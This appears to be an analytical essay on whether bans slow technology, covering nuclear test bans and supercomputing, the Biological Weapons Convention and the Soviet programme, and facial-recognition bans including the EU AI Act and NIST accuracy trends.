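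The trend includes ASCI's own machines, so growth without them might have been slower and the true gain larger. But Japan overtook the programme without any nuclear weapons to maintain. Its Earth Simulator, which Japanese scientists used for research on the climate and the Earth's interior, was the fastest computer in the world by a wide margin from 2002 to mid-2004.

The programme probably mattered less to ordinary users. By 2004, companies owned 40 to 50% of the machines on the TOP500, up from about 30% in 1993, but none had owned a top-20 machine for three years. Most computers on the list were clusters of mass-produced processors, and the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) concluded that they had benefited from falling prices in the broad computer market. It also warned that some national security work still needed custom-built systems, which that market would not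 supply. Without the test ban, the largest American machines would probably have arrived a year or two later, but cheaper supercomputers would have spread at much the same pace.

The benefit to computing also depended on the American government's decision to maintain its nuclear arsenal. A ban on spray-can propellants led to little research because companies already had cheap alternatives. The government had no adequate alternative to nuclear tests, and it was willing to pay for one because it still wanted reliable weapons. If it had let its arsenal shrink instead, the same ban might have cut the laboratories' demand for computers.

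### Whether the bans slowed new weapons

No study appears to have measured how test bans affect the pace of weapons design. The American record is hard to interpret because President George H. W. Bush stopped work on new designs in 1992, shortly before the testing moratorium began. The Soviet Union had collapsed, so the military had less need for new weapons and might not have ordered any even if testing had continued.

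The current expansion is better evidence, because the government now wants new weapons and still conducts no nuclear tests. NNSA is running seven warhead modernization programmes at once. In 2025 it produced the first B61-13, a new version of an existing bomb, almost a year ahead of schedule. Its head told Congress in April 2026 that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization". The agency has also combined older efforts into a programme for designing and prototyping weapons quickly. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* gives the programme's proposed 2027 budget as $499 million, up from $305 million for its predecessors. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorize up to two new or modified weapons.

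Supporters of simulation can reasonably take this as proof that the laboratories can still design weapons. Some critics of the test-ban treaty agree, but see that ability as a flaw in the treaty. India objected in 1996 that banning only explosions would let the established nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories, and it refused to sign.

Others think that simulation keeps designers close to what they already know. A simulation is most trustworthy where scientists can compare it with real results, and the United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992. A design very different from the tested ones might work, but nobody could be sure. For the W93, a new submarine warhead, NNSA intends to base the nuclear components on designs that the laboratories have already tested, so that it can certify the weapon without an explosion. The ban therefore seems to have left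 room for modifications and new combinations of tested designs, while discouraging bigger departures. A failed or abandoned idea would probably remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the laboratories have given up.

The constraint should be tighter for countries with fewer past tests to draw on. The United States carried out 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, Britain and China 45 each, North Korea six, India three and Pakistan two. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. On this view, the ban preserves an American lead because it stopped testing when the United States had by far the most data.

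A test ban doesn't prevent countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested after 1996 because no ban bound them. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, has never acknowledged a test, although the Arms Control Association cites strong evidence that it conducted one over the South Atlantic in 1979. A ban also does little to limit the number of weapons. China has greatly expanded its arsenal since 1996 without acknowledging a test in that time.

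### The threat to resume testing

In late October 2025, President Trump announced an order to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the order went to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy tests them, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean a return to nuclear explosions and others took it to mean missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

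Russia also threatened to resume nuclear testing. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny. If the accusation against China were true, it would suggest that a country with only 45 past tests finds simulation insufficient. In August 2026, the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any new test could set off others and start an arms race.

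No country is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since the order. NNSA's budget request for 2027 contains no line for testing weapons, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). A test remains possible, and the Senate committee that wrote the defence bill has asked the agency for briefings on its readiness to carry out an explosive test and on the use of artificial intelligence in weapons design.

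The United States has meanwhile worked on detecting other countries' tests. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to recognize small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of secret testing that American officials allege in China. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*, reported that the US administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

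## The ban on biological weapons

Nuclear test bans leave the weapons legal but are fairly easy to check, because sensors can detect most explosions from far away. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons themselves and allows the underlying science, but no inspectors visit laboratories to check compliance. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

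### What the treaty forbids and permits

Biological weapons use microbes, or toxins that living things produce, to harm people, animals or crops. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use in war. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer the weapons, and they must destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful purposes, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). By November 2026 the treaty had 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

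Article I distinguishes lawful from unlawful work mainly by its purpose. It bans governments from holding microbes or toxins of types or in amounts that they cannot justify for disease prevention, protection or another peaceful use. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes is illegal in any quantity.

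The governments that wrote the Biological Weapons Convention did not intend it to slow biology, and Article X explicitly protects the component technology. In the treaty text that Lewik reproduces, members have a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. They must also apply the treaty in a way that avoids hampering each other's economic or technological development. Nuclear non-proliferation, by contrast, restricts materials and components.

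Since 1987, the treaty's members have exchanged information about their laboratories and defence programmes once a year. The U.S. State Department (2025) counted over 110 such reports in 2024, when the treaty had 186 members. About 40% of members sent nothing, and no international body verifies the reports that the others send. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

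### How the United States gave up its weapons

A scientist could make an ordinary career at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the American programme was based. *Germs*, a history of biological weapons, describes Bill Patrick, who spent two decades at the base, received five patents and became head of product development. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the programme, says that the work had finally succeeded after 25 years when President Richard Nixon ended it.

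Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and toxins in February 1970. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but continued to research defences.

One official reason was that the weapons were unpredictable. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) adds that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had gathered over 5,000 scientists' signatures against biological warfare, discussed them with Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. The National Security Council then agreed overwhelmingly that the weapons were unnecessary. Nixon also wanted credit as a peacemaker. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved as much.

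None of these reasons depended on a treaty, and the decision came more than two years before the convention opened for signature. The convention therefore did not end the American programme, but it may have helped to keep it closed, because a later president who wanted the weapons back would have had to leave the treaty or break it. The United States also had thousands of nuclear warheads and lost relatively little by giving up biological weapons, so its decision is weak evidence about whether a government would give up a weapon it considered essential.

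Only part of Fort Detrick went to cancer research, so the Nixon Foundation overstates the change when it writes that the president stopped all research and ordered the base to become a cancer research centre. The laboratories were presumably useful for cancer research, since many cancer researchers at the time were looking for viruses that cause tumours. Patrick stayed at the base and worked on defence. Myers's findings on research grants would predict this, since defence was the permitted work closest to what Patrick already knew. Nobody seems to have traced how many of his colleagues stayed in defence, moved to medical research or left biology.

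### How the Soviet Union expanded its programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a much larger programme to some time between 1969 and 1971. The expansion was under way when Soviet diplomats signed the convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The relevant government papers are still secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in the civilian part of the programme. Even the managers there lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

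The civilian part was Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes it as a pharmaceutical and vaccine company that served as a cover for weapons work, with about forty research and production sites. The government had already told its health ministry, which ran at least 35 research institutions, to carry out military tasks in biology in 1928. Biopreparat was much larger, and its creation a year after the signing suggests that the treaty affected how the Soviet Union organized the work, if not how much of it there was.

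Estimates of the programme's size differ by more than a factor of two. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, put the total at about 70,000 people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* divides this into about 40,000 at Biopreparat (including about 9,000 scientists and engineers), about 15,000 at military institutes, about 10,000 under the agriculture ministry, and the rest at the Academy of Sciences and other bodies. FAS's *Biological Weapons* gives a total of 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 institutions.

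The estimates may differ partly because they count different people as weapons workers. FAS reports that about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on new weapons and half on cures and antidotes. Leaving out the medical half would lower Alibek's total to about 50,000, still well above the other estimate. The lower estimate may also omit some sites, since Biopreparat alone had about forty. Alibek, who knew Biopreparat from the inside, may have undercounted the military. He gives the defence ministry fewer than half as many people as Biopreparat, but in an earlier article Zilinskas called the ministry's share of the programme the larger and more important one.

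The expansion drew on genetic engineering, which scientists in the United States were just beginning to develop. Soviet biology was far behind. Stalin's purges had removed many able microbiologists in the 1930s, and the state had then spent decades backing Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. According to Zilinskas, biologists who wanted to bring the new methods to the Soviet Union decided to "play the military card". They persuaded the armed forces, which had money, that genetic engineering could produce better weapons.

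The Soviet Union's banned weapons program helped to pay for the country's biotechnology. By the 1980s Biopreparat, an agency in that program, was responsible for most Soviet biotechnological production, including civilian products. If the Soviet government had obeyed the treaty, its civilian biotechnology might well have started later, although Soviet biologists might have found another sponsor. The program's secrecy must also have limited how much other scientists could learn from the work.

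### How outsiders found out

The American government publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty in 1984 but had little idea of the scale of the Soviet programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, he described a programme ten times the size Western experts had assumed. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to open the sites to inspection. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had violated the convention and ordered it to stop.

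By then the violation had lasted about 17 years, since the treaty took effect, in a programme with tens of thousands of employees. If a violation of that size could escape notice for so long, a much smaller one could today. Satellites and better intelligence may help, but a biological laboratory looks much the same from outside whatever its staff are doing.

### Whether American restraint encouraged the Soviet programme

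Some people argue that the treaty and the end of the American programme made the Soviet programme more attractive. If the United States had no biological weapons, the Soviet Union could have a monopoly on them, and without inspections it ran little risk of getting caught. On this view, an application ban without inspections favours whoever is willing to cheat. Bostrom similarly feared that a ban on a dangerous machine would leave it to less scrupulous countries.

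*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, found that false stories spread by American intelligence officers after 1969 helped convince Soviet leaders that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of at least one weapon for that reason.

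These two arguments are hard to combine because a Soviet leader who wanted a monopoly had to believe that the Americans had stopped, while one who feared falling behind had to believe that they had not. Soviet officials may have disagreed about this or changed their minds. But if the main problem was disbelief, it arose because the Soviet Union could not reliably confirm American restraint and American officers were working to hide it, and the restraint itself did no harm.

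Either argument better explains the programme's growth than its existence. By 1969, Soviet leaders had been developing biological weapons for four decades, while the Geneva Protocol was in force and, for much of that time, while the United States had its own programme. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, had said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use them against an aggressor. Zilinskas attributes the later expansion to the threats that Soviet leaders perceived, the way the military acquired weapons, and the biologists' search for money. These motives could have driven the expansion without any encouragement from Washington.

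The timing also counts against blaming the treaty, because the leadership had decided to expand the programme before anyone signed, if Zilinskas's dates are right. But it could have foreseen a weak treaty, since its own diplomats were negotiating one, and the lack of inspections surely made the expansion safer to carry out. The government's papers are still closed, so it isn't possible to say how much smaller the programme would have been otherwise.

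### Whether the ban changed the direction of biotechnology

Civilian biotechnology grew throughout this period. Scientists in California first joined DNA from different organisms in 1972, the year the convention opened for signature. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method, was founded in 1976, and by 1982 American regulators had approved human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. The convention has been in force for almost the whole history of the industry, so there is no earlier period to compare with. The same problem affects the ban on edited embryos. No study appears to have estimated how fast biotechnology would have grown without the convention.

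The ban is unlikely to have had a large effect on the progress of biology. Biological weapons never had commercial customers, so the ban closed no market, and companies and health agencies could still pay for medical research. The most likely loss was military funding. Nuclear weapons laboratories helped pay for faster computers, and an openly funded biological arms race might have paid for faster progress in genetics. The Soviet experience makes that plausible for a country where civilian funding was scarce. The gain would probably have been smaller in the United States, where civilian funding was plentiful and defensive research still brought in some military money.

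The ban had a clearer effect on how scientists could work on weapons. A biologist with Patrick's interests can no longer take a publicly acknowledged job improving biological weapons, or expect professional credit for it. A government that wants such weapons has to recruit in secret and invent cover stories, which must make the work slower and more expensive. Secrecy also cuts weapons scientists off from criticism by outside colleagues. The effect of these obstacles would be hard to measure. They evidently did not deter the Soviet Union, but they may deter smaller or poorer governments.

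UN Secretary-General António Guterres credits the treaty with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years. The United States currently accuses only two members of running offensive programmes. That is consistent with Guterres's view, but it is also what one would expect if most governments agreed with Nixon's advisers that the weapons were unnecessary. The treaty probably strengthens that judgement by making the weapons disreputable, though nobody has separated the effect of the treaty from the effect of the judgement.

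The knowledge behind biological weapons has advanced for half a century, so a country that restarted an old programme today would begin with far better methods than it had before. The State Department says that North Korea can use CRISPR, a tool that scientists developed for entirely peaceful reasons. It also considers China probably capable of using publicly available AI tools for work relevant to biological weapons. Similar concerns have led some AI companies to restrict their models' biological capabilities. The same advances in knowledge have also improved vaccines and disease detection, so they do not necessarily favour the attacker.

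### The exception for defensive research

The convention's design resembles differential development because it permits protective work while forbidding weapons. But people developing a defence often need the same microbes, equipment and skills as people developing a weapon. Whether they comply with Article I depends on what they intend to do with the equipment, which inspectors cannot determine by counting machines.

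Iran's case shows how hard it can be to judge compliance with the treaty. The State Department believes that Iran has not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that it could use its legitimate public health and defence work to produce them if its leaders asked. The department does not know whether the leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option. It also says it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted research and drug production from work the treaty would prohibit. If this is accurate, a country can come close to a weapon without clearly breaking the treaty.

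The exception also gives violators a way to explain their work. Biopreparat did produce medicines and vaccines, which made it a good cover. Zilinskas writes that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have again described the Soviet programme as purely defensive. Russia has consistently said in its yearly reports on its defence research that there is "nothing new to declare".

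Genuinely defensive research can cause suspicion too. Fort Detrick continued to study dangerous microbes after 1969, as the treaty allows, and that may have made the false American stories easier to believe. Russia now makes similar accusations about laboratories in Ukraine that received American money. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), the Russian defence ministry said in June that newly released American intelligence papers included a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. The ministry called the papers further evidence that Ukraine had violated the convention. But public health laboratories around the world study these diseases, so studying them is not by itself evidence of a weapons programme.

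More openness would help, though mainly with governments that have no secret programme. The State Department suggests that complete yearly reports from Iran might clear up some of the doubts. Iran has submitted only two since 2011, both incomplete. A government with a secret programme could report thoroughly on its lawful laboratories and omit the secret work.

### Accusations and negotiations in 2025 and 2026

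The State Department's April 2025 review found that Russia and North Korea both had offensive programmes in violation of the treaty. It said Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and was still renovating a military institute near Moscow that once turned viruses into weapons. North Korea, a member since 1987, has submitted no yearly report since 1990. The review also raised concerns about China and Iran. Chinese military medical institutions were studying toxins, and China had never shown that it eliminated the programme the United States believes it ran until at least the late 1980s.

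These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and much of the evidence is secret. They are still the most detailed official findings available, because the treaty has no body that could make independent ones. Governments mostly raise their suspicions with each other directly, or not at all. The United States held no talks with Russia or Iran about compliance in 2024. In October 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reported that American officials had formally asked Russia for information about a purported plague scare, without accusing it of weapons work.

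A working group of treaty members has spent four years on ways to strengthen the convention and is supposed to present its proposals to a review conference in 2027. Compliance and verification is one of its seven subjects. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the group's August 2026 session. With five negotiating days left, delegates had made progress on a body that would follow developments in science and technology, but they remained divided over the technology itself. Some governments wanted easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insisted on their right to refuse transfers that might contribute to weapons.

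American support for a stronger treaty is uncertain. DiNanno (2026), the State Department official in charge of arms control, told a Senate committee in March that agreements without verification and enforcement offer only "the illusion of security". The testimony was about arms control in general, and it could support either adding inspections to the convention or trusting the convention less.

The working group met again on 7 December 2026. In a video message, Guterres told the delegates that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if the delegates agree on inspections, inspectors will have to decide what a laboratory's work is for, which is much harder than detecting a nuclear explosion.

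## Bans on facial recognition

Bans on facial recognition, much like the Biological Weapons Convention, separate lawful from unlawful work by its purpose. Software that unlocks a phone and software that identifies a stranger in a crowd use mostly the same technology. Since 2019, American cities, technology companies and the European Union have restricted some uses of facial recognition, mainly by the police, and left most others alone. These bans have run longer than any others on a use of AI, but nobody appears to have directly measured their effect on the technology.

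### How software compares faces

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares templates instead of pictures. The first fully automatic system, which Takeo Kanade built about 50 years ago for a doctoral thesis, located landmarks such as the corners of the mouth and compared their positions. Modern systems use neural networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that engineers train these networks on pairs of photographs. Training adjusts the network's settings, typically tens of millions of numbers, to make the two templates more alike if the photographs show the same person and less alike if they show different people. After enough pairs, the network can compare people whose faces were not in the training data.

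Each comparison produces a similarity score. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) points out that such a system only calculates how closely two faces resemble each other and doesn't really recognize anyone. Somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a score counts as a match. Raising the cutoff reduces false matches but misses more true ones.

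Unlocking a phone compares the face in front of the camera with a single template, the owner's. A police search compares one photograph with a whole gallery, such as millions of mugshots or driving licence photos. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests software for such searches in two ways, which its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) calls "investigation" and "identification". In investigation, the software lists the highest-scoring candidates, however low the scores, for a person to examine. In identification, it lists only candidates that score above a cutoff.

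Live recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist. Suppose 50,000 people walk past and the watchlist has 2,000 names. That takes 100 million comparisons, so software that wrongly matches one pair in a million would raise about 100 false alarms. A phone with the same error rate would unlock for one stranger in a million. People in a crowd also don't stop and face the camera, which makes their templates less reliable. Live recognition is therefore the hardest of these tasks, but better networks help with all of them.

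### City bans and their reversals

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. The ban was a precaution, because the city's police were not using the technology at the time, according to MIT Technology Review. A mistake by a number plate reader had added to the pressure for a ban. It led six officers to force a driver to her knees at gunpoint, and the city spent about $500,000 to settle the lawsuits. Fortune (2019) reports that officials came to see such errors as part of a wider danger of abusive surveillance.

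Other cities soon followed. New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020) counted 13 more bans on government use by that September, in California, Massachusetts and Maine. Portland, Oregon, had just banned commercial use as well. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts about 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and no new ones in 2022 or 2023. Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* found only 17 full or partial bans in force in 2022. The sources probably differ in which partial bans they include.

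Some governments soon loosened their bans or let them expire. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and replaced the ban with looser rules in 2022, when the mayor argued that the technology would help fight rising violent crime. Virginia stopped local police from using facial recognition directly in 2021 and allowed specified uses a year later. Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* reports that California let a three-year moratorium on facial recognition with police body cameras expire after a bill to renew it fell two votes short.

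Restrictions have also continued to appear. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee police had stopped using facial recognition by September 2026 under a departmental ban. Court cases involving earlier searches are still going on.

### The company withdrawals and the moratorium bill

In June 2020, during mass protests against police violence, IBM told Congress it would no longer offer or develop facial recognition. Microsoft and Amazon then said they would not sell it to state and local police. New America notes that technology companies had lobbied hard against bans until shortly before then.

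The promises by Microsoft and Amazon covered one group of customers, so both companies could keep working on the technology. Amazon announced a one-year pause, then extended it indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would wait for a national law, which Congress has not passed. IBM's promise was broader, but in 2023 the company took on a British government contract for a system that matches faces and fingerprints. IBM said this did not break its promise because the system would not be used for mass surveillance.

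Police still had other suppliers after the three companies withdrew. In January 2021, after rioters attacked the United States Capitol, the Miami police assigned two detectives to search for faces with software from Clearview, a company that collects photographs from the internet. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) cites this as evidence of how common the technology had become. Other vendors probably replaced nearly all the sales that the three companies gave up.

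Four Democratic members of Congress proposed a wider restriction in 2020, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and barred state and local police from buying it with federal money. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in later years, but it made little progress. Federal use has since grown, and immigration officers now use facial recognition to identify people and check their immigration status. The bill would have affected many more purchases than the city bans, but because it did not pass, the effect of a national ban in the United States remains untested.

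### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union went further than the United States. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, and Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI in all member states. The original bans included live identification by the police, the mass collection of face images and some emotion recognition, and the EU has since added to them.

The first of these prohibitions concerns live facial recognition by police in places open to the public. *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) summarizes the exceptions. Police may use live recognition to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent an imminent terrorist threat, and to find suspects in a short list of very serious crimes. They normally need permission beforehand from a court or an independent authority. Searching recorded video after a crime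 remains legal under less strict rules. The prohibition covers only the use of live recognition systems, so European companies can still develop them and sell them abroad.

Article 5 also forbids companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras. This is closer to an input restriction, because it limits the data that a recognition system needs, but it may have little effect on accuracy. Clearview says it has collected more than 70 billion images, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks it probably searches most of these and trains its software on far fewer.

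The prohibition on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools. Emotion recognition software uses a person's face, voice or movements to infer emotions or states such as anger or boredom. Except for medical or safety purposes, employers may not use it to monitor staff, and schools may not use it to check whether pupils are paying attention. Companies also may not sell it for the forbidden purposes. The law's stated reasons are that the science behind such software is doubtful and that workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse it. The software remains legal in many other settings, such as market research, although other rules apply there.

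Some companies gave up emotion recognition before the ban. In 2022, two years before the EU adopted the law, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw software that inferred emotions from faces. As with CFC spray cans, a later fall in sales or research could therefore reflect the doubts that led to the ban rather than the ban itself.

### Live recognition in Italy and Britain

The exceptions in Article 5 take effect only in countries that pass a law allowing them, as Italy did in 2026. At the end of July, EU officials warned that the Italian draft conflicted with the AI Act. The government then limited what police could do with data from public places, gave the judicial authorities more control, and approved the decree on 4 August.

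Under the decree, police may use live recognition to prevent a specific, serious threat or to find missing people and victims of certain crimes. A prosecutor must authorize each use, although in urgent cases police may begin first and request permission within 24 hours. Police must build a separate database for each operation and delete it afterwards, and they may not use images copied in bulk from the internet. Il Post reports that critics wanted a judge to give permission instead, because prosecutors are a party to criminal cases.

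Italy's decree permitting police to use live facial recognition came into force on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It is unclear whether police have used the technology under the decree yet, although the trade press treated the decree's entry into force as the start of live recognition in Italy, as in McConvey (2026), *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*.

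Britain is outside the EU and has no comparable ban. Police in London made 173 arrests during a six-month trial of live facial recognition and plan to have fixed cameras in central London by Christmas 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Londra, AI contro il crimine* (2026). The contrast suggests but does not prove that Article 5 has held back police use in EU countries. British police had been using live recognition for years before the EU adopted the law, so public attitudes and police practice already differed.

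### Police use in cities with bans

Some police forces got around city bans by asking other agencies for help. San Francisco's police asked other agencies to search for a face at least five times after 2019 and never got a match, while Austin's made at least 13 requests from 2020 onward, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*. The Washington Post found both figures in a review of police documents. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* quotes San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, as saying, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." Virginia's partial ban had a similar gap because state police could still run searches for local departments.

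These numbers are small. Police in Long Beach, a Californian city about half the size of San Francisco, ran more than 4,000 searches between 2009 and 2020, or roughly 350 a year. San Francisco's known total would have to be hundreds of times larger to match that rate. Some requests probably left no record, but the ban seems to have kept searches rare. San Francisco's police were not using the technology beforehand, so the ban prevented them from adopting it rather than ending an established practice.

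After New Orleans lifted its ban, police there used facial recognition 13 times between October 2022 and July 2023. The searches produced possible identities in five cases, two of them wrong, and led to no arrests. Repeal did not immediately lead to heavy use because the city's rules sent requests to a state analysis centre and limited them to certain crimes. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that police later got around these rules too. Shortly before The Washington Post published an investigation of the practice, police said they would suspend it.

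Elsewhere, use has continued on a much larger scale. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 10% of American police departments use facial recognition. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with its help in their first five years of using it. The city bans therefore affected police use mainly in the cities that passed them, and did not stop it completely there.

### Accuracy since the first bans

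Vendor tests offer the best record of progress in the component technology, and they show that progress was very fast before the bans. NIST, which tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers in 2018, found that software had become 20 times better since 2014 at finding a matching photograph in a database. That is equivalent to halving the errors about every 11 months. Much of the gain came from a one-time switch to deep learning, the use of large neural networks.

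Errors kept falling after San Francisco's ban and the company withdrawals. Brendan Klare, a co-founder of the vendor ROC, reviewed the record for a NIST conference. As Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, describes it, vendors' error rates fell exponentially from 2017 to 2022, and more slowly from 2023. To see where progress had slowed, Klare compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The last column below converts the results into the time it would take to halve the errors at the same pace:

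| Type of image | Fall in errors over three years | Time to halve errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | Almost none | – |
| Border kiosk photos | About 1.3-fold | 8 years |
| Visa and border photos | About 1.5-fold | 5 years |
| Faces turned more than 45 degrees | More than 3-fold | Under 2 years |

These results come from one-to-one comparisons. In searches of large mugshot databases, errors were still falling.

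The pattern of the slowdown after 2022 does not fit a delayed effect of the bans. If the loss of police customers had reduced research, progress should have slowed most on difficult images, such as those from street cameras. Instead, it slowed on clear, frontal photographs and continued on faces turned away from the camera. Klare suggests that the easier tests leave little room for improvement, because the remaining errors may involve identical twins, unusable pictures or mistakes in the test data. As a vendor, Klare has an interest in describing progress favourably, but the results come from NIST's tests.

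The range of companies developing facial recognition also makes it unlikely that bans had a large effect. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) records that NIST added 38 algorithms from 31 developers to its tests of database searches in February 2020, and that 11 of those developers were taking part for the first time. Three more companies joined NIST's tests in July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers*. The best results that month came from NEC, SenseTime, Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics and Neurotechnology, and one of NEC's algorithms failed to find the right person in only 0.15% of searches (ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives the full list). None of the six is American, so a ban in San Francisco or Boston could hardly have affected their research.

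The EU's ban has not stopped a European company from leading these tests either. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), based near Paris, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in most of NIST's database search scenarios, including every type of mugshot search. This is to be expected, because the ban covers the use of live recognition but not its development or other uses of facial recognition.

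### Sales, investment and research

The global market for facial recognition was worth almost $9 billion in 2025, and more than a third of it was in the United States. About 131 million Americans use the technology every day, mostly to unlock phones and banking apps. There seems to be no data on how much vendors earned from police in particular cities or how investors responded to the bans.

For a rough estimate of the bans' effect, suppose that police account for a fifth of American sales, and that cities with bans would otherwise have made 5% of police purchases. Both shares are guesses. The bans would then remove 1% of the American market, and research would fall by at most 1.5% under the lost-revenue formula. An effect that small would not show up in NIST's results. Investors may also have feared wider bans, as CFC producers did, but those fears would have faded after 2021 as fewer cities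 passed bans.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the bans changed the amount of research on face or emotion recognition. A good study would compare papers on these subjects with papers on a similar task that no government has restricted, such as recognizing objects in photographs. It would also have to separate the effect of the bans from the effect of the public criticism that preceded them. For example, Microsoft withdrew a well-known collection of ten million celebrity photographs in 2019 after critics objected that people had not consented to the use of their images. Copies remained in circulation, and the Federation of American Scientists still cites the collection as an example of the data that academic researchers use to train models.

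### Police data and commercial software in China

The strongest evidence that a ban on police use could slow commercial products comes from China. The study by Beraja and colleagues, cited in the opening section, covers an industry in which the government is both a major customer and the main source of data. A 2018 police contract required a company to provide a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. A company with access to police video can train its software on it and then use that software in a product for shops.

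Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each firm's new software from official registration records and used a neural network to classify it as commercial, government or general. They classed a contract as data-rich if the local authorities awarding it had already bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and as data-scarce otherwise.

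The study used difference-in-differences, with firms whose first police contract was data-scarce as the comparison group. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of data with the effects of everything else a police contract brings, such as money, reputation and political connections.

In the three years after a contract, firms released about 7.7 more commercial products if the contract was data-rich and 5.8 more if it was data-scarce, after adjusting for the general trend. The difference of 1.9 products (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) is about 20% of what the firms had released before the contract. It was already about 1.0 after one year. The firms with more data also produced 2.9 more government products, so they did not increase one kind of software at the expense of the other.

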